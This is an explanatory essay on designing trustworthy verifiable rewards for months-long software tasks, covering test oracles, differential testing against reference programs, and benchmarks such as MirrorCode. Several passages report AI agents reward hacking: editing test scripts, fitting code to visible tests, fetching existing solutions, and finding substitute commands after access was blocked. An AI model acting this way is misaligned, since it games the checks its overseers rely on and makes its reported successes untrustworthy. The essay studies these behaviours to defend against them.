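# Building trustworthy verifiable rewards for software tasks that take months

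## What a verifiable reward is, and what changes when a task takes months

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes from an AI agent's work, without a person judging each case. An agent here is a language model that can read files, run commands, edit code and submit a result. For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from a test suite, a collection of small checks that run the submitted code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

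AI developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly in programming and mathematics, where a machine can easily check the answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in those two fields, and cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. A machine can run software that would take a skilled person months to build, but deciding whether that software is correct takes much more work than checking a bug fix.

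Training proceeds in rounds. The model attempts the same task many times, and since it chooses its actions partly at random, the attempts come out differently. One complete attempt, from the first action to the submission, is a rollout. The verifier (the whole procedure that turns a submission into a reward, including the tests and whatever guards them) scores each rollout, and the training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that actions from high-scoring rollouts become more likely. In a simple version of the algorithm, each action $a$ that the model took in a situation $s$ moves the parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

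$$(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $R$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The update makes actions from rollouts that scored above the average more likely and actions from those that scored below it less likely. The verifier contributes only the number $R$, so the update reinforces a cheat that scored 1 as strongly as an honest solution that scored 1. If all the attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from the task.

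*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team produces such tasks in bulk for Alibaba's Qwen models. They start with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that the maintainers of a public repository accepted. They separate the fix from the tests that came with it, restore the repository to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair the fault. A script then runs the tests and returns pass or fail. Before using a task, the team confirms that its tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This check is a sensible minimum, but it only shows that the tests can distinguish two particular programs, and an agent in training will submit thousands of others.

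So the verifier makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a submission that earns the reward without doing what the task intended, and a false negative is one that does what the task intended but earns nothing. The Qwen Team found tests that checked behaviour unrelated to the task description, which can cause both errors. They also found tests that required the output to reproduce a typo from the original code, so an agent that spelled the word correctly would fail.

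### Two ways to cheat

Some false positives are accidents. Others come from reward hacking, where the agent earns the reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two forms of it. An agent can tailor its work to the checks, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Or it can attack or bypass the verifier, for instance by editing the script that runs the tests, reading the answers from a file that the designer forgot to remove, or downloading the finished solution.

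The distinction matters because the defences differ. Adding tests or hiding them from the agent makes fitting harder, but neither stops an agent that can rewrite the test script, because it can make any number of tests pass.

Both forms are common in practice. The Qwen Team's automated review of rollouts from one of its models flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them and tampering with the testing machinery in about 8%. Neither seemed to help rollouts pass. Those with tampering passed 41% of the time, against 60% for the model overall, though part of that gap may be because agents tamper when they are stuck on a hard task. Fetching an existing solution was rarer, at about 4%, but those rollouts passed 72% of the time. The fetched code may be correct, but training on it teaches the model to search for answers when it should be debugging.

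When one route is blocked, an agent often tries another. Rogero collects cases from 2026 in which agents that had lost access to some GitHub commands looked for others with the same effect. Rogero also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs.

### Why rare success makes a good verifier bad

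How much damage false positives do depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly. Let $g$ be the share of rollouts that truly solve the task, $b$ the false-negative rate (the share of those true solutions that the verifier refuses), and $e$ the share of all rollouts that earn the reward without solving the task. The genuine rewards then make up $g(1-b)$ of all rollouts and the false ones $e$, so the share of rewarded rollouts that are genuine is

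$$\frac{g(1-b)}{g(1-b) + e}$$

When a verifier never rejects a right answer ($b = 0$) and wrongly rewards one rollout in a hundred ($e = 1\%$), the share of rewards that are genuine depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent solves half of its attempts, 50 of every 51 rewarded rollouts are correct, so 98% of the rewards are genuine. If it solves 2% of its attempts, only two thirds of the rewards are genuine. The same thing happens in screening for rare diseases, where many of the positive results from a fairly accurate test are false because few of the people tested are ill.

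| Rollouts that truly solve the task ($g$) | Genuine share of rewards when $e$ = 1% | Genuine share of rewards when $e$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

To get back to 98% at a success rate of 2%, the designer would have to cut false rewards to about one rollout in 2,500.

Training then reinforces whatever mix of honest solutions and cheats earned reward. Suppose a developer keeps only the rewarded rollouts from the 2% case and trains the model until it reproduces them exactly. Honest successes rise from 2% to 67% of attempts, cheats rise from 1% to 33%, and the measured pass rate reaches 100%. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the pass rate still doesn't show which of the two is growing. Cheating probably also has an advantage, because a trick that fools one test script works on every task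 that uses the script, whereas an honest solution to one large project helps only partly with the next.

This problem is worse when there are few attempts, as there will be when each one takes an agent days. With 64 rollouts, a 2% success rate and a 1% rate of false rewards, there is roughly a 13% chance that the batch contains at least one rewarded cheat and no honest success, in which case the model learns from that task only how to cheat on it.

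$e$ probably rises as tasks get harder. One benchmark that Rogero reviews found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to hack on harder variants. (Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether *more capable* models hack more; on one benchmark of long coding tasks, they hacked less.) For an unguarded verifier, 1% is also unrealistically low as a starting point. The Qwen Team trained a model without monitoring and then ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks from real repositories. It passed without any flagged shortcut in 36% of rollouts and passed with one in 41%. By the formula, fewer than half of its passes were clean, even though these were single bug fixes, where honest success was not rare. This is a rough estimate, because some of the flagged rollouts might have succeeded anyway.

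False negatives also become more common as projects grow. Suppose a verifier runs 1,000 checks and gives a reward only if all of them pass, and each check has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly failing a correct program. The verifier then rejects 63% of correct programs. At a success rate of 2% and $e = 1\%$, this lowers the share of rewards that go to correct programs from 67% to 42%.

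### How long a task AI can do now

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time humans took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

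In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found some abilities still improving exponentially. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months.

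The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than their absolute values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times carry a systematic error. Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so some early growth in the horizon required little gain in ability. Outside this range, he found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time.

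A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run or how long it needs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Likewise, a "months-long" task here is one that would take a skilled person months of full-time work, even if an agent finishes it in days or weeks. The parts of the work must also depend on one another. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A better example is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes another fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

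Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, a model with a 16-hour horizon is about 20 months of progress away from a 50% success rate on such projects. If the estimate of its horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, that changes by about five months. But developers who want a model to reach that point will presumably train it on long projects well before then, while it still fails nearly all of them, as in the lower rows of the table.

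An average success rate can hide this. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks close to that length, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. On a task that the model never solves, every reward it earns is false, however small $e$ is. The Qwen Team also found far more unclear instructions and mismatched tests among the tasks that none of their rollouts solved, so a designer who sees a success rate of zero should suspect the verifier as well as the model.

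All these horizons come from tasks with clean, automatic scoring, which overstates what the models can do. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an algorithm scores it, which suggests that a fair amount of work passes its tests without being good. The gap is wider on open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations models had designed for them were useful.

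### Three demands on a reward

The Qwen Team argues that a reward should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable reward is practical to compute at the scale of training. A faithful one reflects what the user actually wanted rather than a narrow substitute. A robust one stays accurate while an increasingly strong model optimises against it. They argue that most existing methods meet two of these three requirements. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges are scalable and more faithful, but a strong model learns to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but having them grade every rollout would be too expensive.

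This is a useful way to divide the problem, although calling tests "relatively robust" seems inconsistent with the team's own results on SWE-bench Verified. The tests there may have been sound, but the model got around them, which is no better for training than if the tests had been flawed. It seems safer to require the whole verifier to be robust, including the machine it runs on and the files the agent can reach.

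Cost matters less for long projects than for short tasks, because when an agent spends days on a rollout, a verifier that takes an hour adds little to the total cost. Faithfulness is harder to achieve because a specification for months of work leaves most of the details open, and the Qwen Team say that tests written in advance cannot cover them. Robustness is also harder to achieve, for the reasons above.

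The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. They rely partly on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. The theorem gives their conclusion only limited support, because a verifier needs to judge only the submissions for one project, on inputs that its designer chooses. Some projects also have a very good source of correct answers to judge those submissions against.

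To build a reward for a long project, the designer first has to find that source, which might be an existing program, a physical machine or a set of general rules that any correct output must obey. The next step is to compare the agent's output with the source, and people who write emulators (software that imitates a computer or games console) and processor simulators have decades of experience with this. The designer then has to choose which tests to hold back from the agent, close off the verifier and attack it before the agent does, and decide how to reward half-finished work and design quality that tests miss. Once training begins, someone has to watch for signs that the agent is earning reward for work that doesn't serve the project's purpose. A designer would face all of these decisions in building a reward for an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's handheld console from 2001.

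## Choosing where the right answers come from

Checking whether a program's output is right is often harder than running the program. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is right. *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, points out that people write many programs because they don't know the answer. A large software project has a more ordinary version of the problem. Its right answers mostly exist somewhere, but the designer of the reward needs many thousands of them.

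### Four kinds of oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collects 694 publications on the subject and sorts them by where the oracle gets its information.

A specified oracle uses a formal description of what the program should do. For example, a stack is a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. If the stack isn't full, adding an item and then removing one should give back the original stack. A test can check the code against this rule, and if they disagree, either the code or the rule is wrong.

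A derived oracle gets its answers from other things developers have produced, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. For example, developers who speed up a spreadsheet's calculations can require the new version to match the old version's results on every saved file. Barr and colleagues also classify differential testing (comparing independently written programs on the same inputs) and metamorphic relations (rules linking a program's outputs on related inputs) as derived oracles.

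Implicit oracles detect behaviour that is wrong in almost any program. A tester can feed random files to an image viewer and check whether it crashes, without knowing what any of the images should look like. This finds real faults, but it makes a poor reward on its own, because a program that does nothing never crashes.

If none of these is available, a person has to act as the oracle, for instance by judging whether a web page's layout is readable. Much of the research on human oracles tries to reduce the effort this takes. Barr and colleagues describe one attempt to hire online crowd workers. It was feasible, but the researchers had trouble explaining the tests clearly and supplying enough documentation.

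One shortcut is to infer the rules from the program itself. The tool Daikon watches a program run and lists properties that held every time, and people then throw out the wrong ones. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, people mistook half of the incorrect rules for correct ones. Engineers asked to approve expected answers written by an AI model may well make the same mistake.

### Soundness and completeness

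An oracle can be wrong in two ways, and Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give each a precise definition. Let $o(t, p)$ mean that the oracle passes program $p$ on test $t$, and let $\mathrm{corr}_t(t, p, s)$ mean that $p$ really does behave correctly on $t$ according to the specification $s$. Then the oracle is

$$\text{complete if } \mathrm{corr}_t(t, p, s) \Rightarrow o(t, p), \qquad \text{sound if } o(t, p) \Rightarrow \mathrm{corr}_t(t, p, s)$$

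A complete oracle passes all correct behaviour, so it causes no false negatives. For example, an oracle that accepts only 1⅓ is incomplete if 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application. A sound oracle passes only correct behaviour, so it causes no false positives on the tests it judges. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs is usually unsound.

Staats and colleagues observe that testers mostly design their oracles to be complete, and that oracles in practice are rarely sound. Favoring completeness is reasonable in ordinary development, where false alarms waste time and nobody is trying to cheat the tests. For training on hard tasks, soundness probably matters more. In the earlier case, 2% of rollouts succeed and another 1% earn false rewards, so 67% of rewards are genuine. If the verifier also rejected a fifth of the correct programs, the genuine share would fall to 62%,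 whereas doubling false rewards to 2% of rollouts would lower it to 50%.

These definitions apply to one test at a time, so an oracle can be sound on every test in a suite while the suite as a whole passes a bad program. Also, $s$ stands for what people want from the software, which may differ from any document they wrote, and the agent sees only the document.

### What a finite test suite can establish

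If the oracle is sound on every test in a suite, a program that passes behaves correctly on those inputs, at least in the runs the verifier observed. If the oracle is complete, a single failure shows that the program is wrong.

Passing a test suite proves nothing about inputs outside it, since a program could store the answers to the tests and produce nonsense everywhere else. A suite can avoid this by covering every possible input, but that is feasible only for very small problems. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers allows 65,536 combinations, which a computer can try in an instant. With two 64-bit numbers, a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about $10^{22}$ years.

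Anyone who concludes from passing tests that a program works in general is also making an assumption about how the program came to pass them. With human developers, people usually assume that the developers were trying to solve the problem and didn't write the code around the tests. This is mostly true, but it's much less safe to assume of an agent whose training rewards it for passing.

Another difficulty is that short tests can miss faults in programs that keep internal state, as emulators do. Staats and colleagues give the example of a small program that should output, at each step, the number it received one step earlier, but mistakenly stores double that number. The inputs range from −49 to 50, and all 100 possible one-step tests pass because the first output is always 0. A random two-step test has a 99% chance of exposing the fault. An oracle that also inspects the stored value catches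 it even with the one-step tests. For this kind of software, a few long tests, or checks on the internal state, can be more useful than many short tests.

### Finding a source for a particular project

A task designer should first look for an existing source of right answers outside the test suite. This could be a reference program (one whose outputs the designer accepts as correct), a published standard, a physical device, or a specification precise enough for a machine to check a proof against it.

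These sources differ in how easily they yield new answers. A program or a device can respond to any new input, so it can supply fresh tests throughout training. With a standard, someone has to read it to work out the answer to each test. A formal specification can cover every input at once, but Barr and colleagues note that developers seldom have one, and that existing specifications may omit relevant behaviour or describe it too abstractly to compare with real output.

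The designer then has to work out how much of the intended behaviour the source determines, and decide who or what will judge the rest. The answers vary greatly between projects.

For a C compiler, the designer has both a language standard and several mature compilers to check against. The oracle should compare what the compiled programs do when they run. If it compared their machine code, it would reject almost every correct submission, since two correct compilers will translate the same program into different instructions. The standard leaves some behaviour open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so the test programs mustn't depend on it. That leaves little to judgement, mainly how helpful the error messages are and how well the agent has designed the compiler's own code.

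A port of a library to another programming language has an even more complete source, because the original's behaviour defines the right answer in nearly every case, bugs included. The designer has to decide in advance whether the port should reproduce those bugs. Otherwise an agent that fixes one will lose the reward for a change most users would want. The designer also has to check the original's test suite before reusing it, since it may call internal functions that a port doesn't need. Whether the port reads like natural code in the new language is a matter of judgement.

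Right answers are much harder to find for a chat product, such as a messaging app for teams. A program can check that each message arrives once, or that someone who has left a group can't read its new messages, but most of what makes the app good isn't in any existing source. For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that operates the page in a live browser. For everyday coding help, it describes using users' reactions as the signal. Those reactions are close to what people want, but only 3.5% of users' follow-up messages to a coding assistant expressed approval.

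If the designer instead asked for a copy of an existing chat app, that app would become a reference program and much of the difficulty would go away. This is a reason to prefer ports, copies and emulators as training projects, but an agent trained only on imitation gets little practice at deciding what to build.

For an emulator, the right answers come from the original machine, which defines correct behaviour down to individual clock cycles, including behaviour that the manufacturer never documented. But someone has to run test programs on a real console and record the results. Existing emulators are easier to consult but contain mistakes, so when an emulator and the console disagree, the console's result should be used. The console's results don't determine how closely the copy needs to match it, so the designer has to specify whether the agent should build an emulator that runs every popular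 game or one that matches the hardware at every cycle.

### Checking the tests against the instruction

Even when the tests have a good source, the task description may not tell the agent what they require. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A user reported that a date form crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which the user never mentioned. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already did for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

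Faulty tests are common among tasks that models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. Including tasks with other faults, 59.4% had serious problems. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI had selected hard tasks, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

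The Qwen Team built a judging agent to find such tasks before training. The agent can read files and run commands in a copy of the repository, and it receives the description, the test script and, in some versions, the original fix. It rates the description on a four-point scale from well defined to nearly impossible to understand. It also decides whether the tests are consistent with the description, stricter than it (which causes false negatives) or more lenient (which causes false positives). The team runs the agent three or five times on each task and takes the majority verdict.

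One failed description consisted of the words "do-while loop", although the tests also required an unrelated operator. Another referred the reader to a private Slack channel.

The team compared the agent's verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the agent's positive verdicts that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of human-labelled positives that the agent finds.

| Version of the judging agent | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match instruction: precision / recall |
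|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97% / 92% | 74% / 79% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97% / 90% | 73% / 85% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 96% / 92% | 73% / 77% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 100% / 86% | 79% / 79% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples and the original fix | 100% / 83% | 76% / 87% |

The agent is good at recognising a clear instruction but much worse at judging whether the tests match it. The label names suggest that a positive verdict means the task is fine. If so, about a quarter of the tasks that the last version judges to be well matched are not. The sample also seems small. The percentages are consistent with 47 well-matched tasks, in which case the gain in recall from showing the agent the original fix is four tasks.

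Filtering still seems to have helped. The model trained on the filtered tasks improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and did about as well as before on SWE-bench Verified.

Aggarwal and Hu got better results with a simpler method, though on a different set of tasks. They gave two models from different companies only the description and the tests, and asked whether every correct fix a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. This caught 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. If a quarter of a pool of tasks had this fault, discarding the flagged ones would reduce the share to about 4%. The true share would probably be higher, because the labelled tasks were clear cases and they did not measure accuracy on borderline ones. Aggarwal and Hu also found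 that showing the models the original fix changed about as many verdicts as asking again, so the Qwen Team's four-task gain may be noise.

Their method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI had paid engineers to screen them. It also flagged 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI counted all kinds of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found similar rates, 27% with an automated pipeline and 34% with human reviewers.

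### When nobody solves a task

Later work supports the Qwen Team's finding that unsolved tasks are often badly specified. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. *PAIChecker* (2026) found mismatches between the reported issue and the accepted change in 13.6% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in 41.2% of the hardest ones.

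An AI judge might flag a task as badly specified only because it is hard. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and reran 2,186 failed submissions, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests would let more submissions through in any case, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed submissions passed. Five tasks accounted for most of those passes. In four of them, the submissions the researchers inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement covered.

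The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were rejecting correct work. But the second figure also shows that loosening a test can replace false negatives with false positives, which does more harm than good when success is rare. Adding the missing requirement to the instruction is usually safer.

Leaving such tasks in the training set does more than waste rollouts, because the model sometimes passes them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Rewarding that rollout teaches the model to recall a particular repository.

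Longer tasks leave more room for unstated requirements. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark and in both SWE-Marathon tasks it audited, although two tasks are too few to give a rate. A designer who has a reference program doesn't have to write down every requirement. The designer can tell the agent to match the program's output on every valid input, and let the agent run the program whenever the instruction is unclear. The instruction and the tests are then both based on the reference program.

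## Comparing the agent's program with a reference program

Once the designer has a reference program, the verifier can score a submission by giving both programs the same input and checking whether they produce the same output. Testers call this differential testing. They have mostly used it to find bugs, with an engineer looking into each difference to decide which program is wrong. Nobody does that during training, so the verifier has to treat every difference as the agent's mistake. The designer therefore has to deal with harmless differences and errors in the reference beforehand.

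### The procedure

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers this way. A compiler translates source code into a program a machine can run, so each test input was a small C program.

The first step is to generate inputs. If the program is a compiler, random characters work badly because it rejects them almost at once and most of its code never runs. McKeeman's team worked up through seven levels of input quality, from random characters to programs that obey all the rules of C and print enough to expose a mistake. Command-line options are inputs too, and the first time the team generated them at random, they found a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files.

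Next, a test harness runs all the compilers on the input. If the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, it probably has a bug. If a comparison compiler does so, the harness throws the test away. If all of them finish, the harness normalises the outputs, removing differences that don't matter, and then compares them. McKeeman's team printed only a few significant digits of each decimal number, because they weren't looking for rounding errors.

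The last step is to investigate the differences. A random test program was 500 or 600 lines long, so the harness repeatedly deleted or simplified parts of it while preserving the difference. This often took 10,000 or more compilations and typically left a few lines, from which a person could tell which compiler was wrong.

For a submission $P$, a reference $R$ and a normalising step $N$, the submission passes on input $x$ if

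$$N(P(x)) = N(R(x))$$

If $N$ removes too little, correct programs fail, for instance because they list the same items in a different order. Removing too much lets wrong programs pass. For example, rounding to three digits hides any error in the fourth, so training would give the agent no reason to get that digit right.

Errors in the reference are harder to remove. McKeeman reports that most of the bugs his team found were in the comparison compilers. If one of those compilers had been the reference for training an agent, each of its bugs could have denied a correct submission its reward. He also notes that when a company replaces an old compiler, differential testing flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, even if the new result is correct. The company may want that, since its customers rely on the old behaviour. But if an agent is told to follow the C standard, rewarding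 it for matching the old compiler contradicts that instruction.

### Choosing inputs with only one right answer

Two correct C compilers can produce programs that behave differently from the same source code. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which the program may do anything. In another 52 cases, the compiler can choose between several options and needn't choose consistently. A random program that triggers any of these can't be used to compare compilers.

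*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a program that writes random C programs with a single meaning. Csmith leaves out some risky constructions, such as recursion. It also analyses each program while writing it, tracking what every pointer might refer to and which variables every function might change, and discards any new piece of code that could give the program more than one meaning. Where analysis isn't enough, it adds checks that run with the program, for instance by replacing ordinary addition with a function that guards against overflow. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from its variables, so the harness has only one number to compare.

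Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct, was the most reliable. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of CompCert, but after the developers responded, six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

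Even a very good reference program is sometimes wrong. In a test on a million random programs, GCC 4.5.0 mistranslated about 0.005%. If a designer used 1,000 such programs as tests and took GCC's answers as correct, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one expected answer was wrong. In that case, a reward that required every test to pass would reject every correct compiler. An easy remedy is to run a second compiler and drop any test on which the two disagree.

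Csmith's restrictions also limit what it can test. In 2011 it didn't generate strings, floating-point numbers, dynamic memory allocation or function pointers. An agent rewarded only for passing Csmith tests could leave all of these out of its compiler and still earn full reward, though most real C programs need them. The compiler therefore has to be tested on ordinary programs as well as on random ones with a single right answer.

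### Voting among several references

With three or more references, the verifier can take the majority's answer as correct. This works well if the references make different mistakes. Suppose each of three references is wrong on one input in a thousand. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on about three inputs in a million. But if all three share a tenth of their errors, the majority is wrong on about 100 inputs in a million.

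Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students couldn't discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that earlier researchers had tested heavily.

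Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

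AI-written programs have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, against an expected 115. Mixing languages would have helped little. Shape of Code counted at least 424 shared failures within each language, so nearly all of the 429 inputs must have caused failures in all three.

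Voting still reduced errors. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues found no failures in 68% of the possible groups. This is more encouraging for building reliable software than for building a reward, because the agent in training is probably another model of the same kind and will tend to make the mistakes that voting doesn't remove. On inputs where the vote is wrong, the verifier would reward the agent for making the same mistake and penalise it for the right answer.

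In the Csmith experiments, Yang, Chen and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs are in stages that work on the compiler's internal version of the code, which differs greatly from one compiler to another. References are therefore probably safer to combine the more differently they work inside and the less source material their developers shared. Several Game Boy Advance emulators whose developers had relied on the same unofficial documentation could easily share its mistakes.

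### From finding bugs to training agents

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed using reference programs to train agents on a very large scale, which they called replication training. Each task consists of a detailed specification and an existing program, and the agent has to write a program that behaves identically. The three run Mechanize, which sells training environments of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

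Their argument is mainly about quantity. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They estimate that developers would need tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work if they used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for a model's initial training. Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, but a great deal of software already exists to copy.

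Barnett and colleagues say the grading is objective, because the copy either behaves like the original or doesn't. That's true for any single input, but the verifier can only check the inputs it runs. They acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering work and that programmers rarely need exact copies. They also doubt that replication alone would teach the open-ended abilities that people have.

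A designer with a reference program can generate new test inputs after the agent has submitted its work, so the agent can't have stored the answers. The designer should test every attempt in a batch on the same new inputs. Otherwise some of the differences in reward will arise because some attempts happened to get easier inputs, and the model will learn from noise.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, is a benchmark that tests whether agents can replicate existing programs. Its 25 target programs all run from the command line and include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent gets the target program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the original program with any arguments, but it can't read the source code or access the internet. It has to design and write the whole replica itself.

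While it works, the agent can score its code on the visible tests as often as it wants. To solve the task, it must also pass the held-out tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. Its output must match the original program's exactly. For scoring, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate machine without the original program, so a submission that secretly calls the original fails. Epoch AI also told agents to try to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the current version.

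The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that rebuilding it would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably calls this near-perfect, but a reward that required every test to pass would give this program the same score as an empty file.

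Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model had solved any of the large tasks at launch, so this run presumably failed too. At that price, a training batch of 64 attempts at one task would cost about $166,000, and if they all failed, the model would learn nothing from them.

MirrorCode launched in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder gives the solve rates at launch as 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Scores on Epoch AI's regular leaderboard aren't comparable with these because the leaderboard uses a harder selection. It drops the small programs and runs each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each attempt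 is limited to 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and seven days. The time limit would have cut off the 19-day run.

The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This is good evidence that memorisation alone doesn't determine the result, but Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helps, and the results don't show how much. For training, the safest targets are private programs, or ones published after the model's training data ends.

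### Why no model solved ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark published a month before MirrorCode's launch, had very different results. It has 200 target programs, ranging from small tools to the SQLite database and the video converter FFmpeg. As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program but not read its code. None of the nine models tested fully solved any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. The same model led MirrorCode at launch, so the difference in results must come from the tasks or the conditions.

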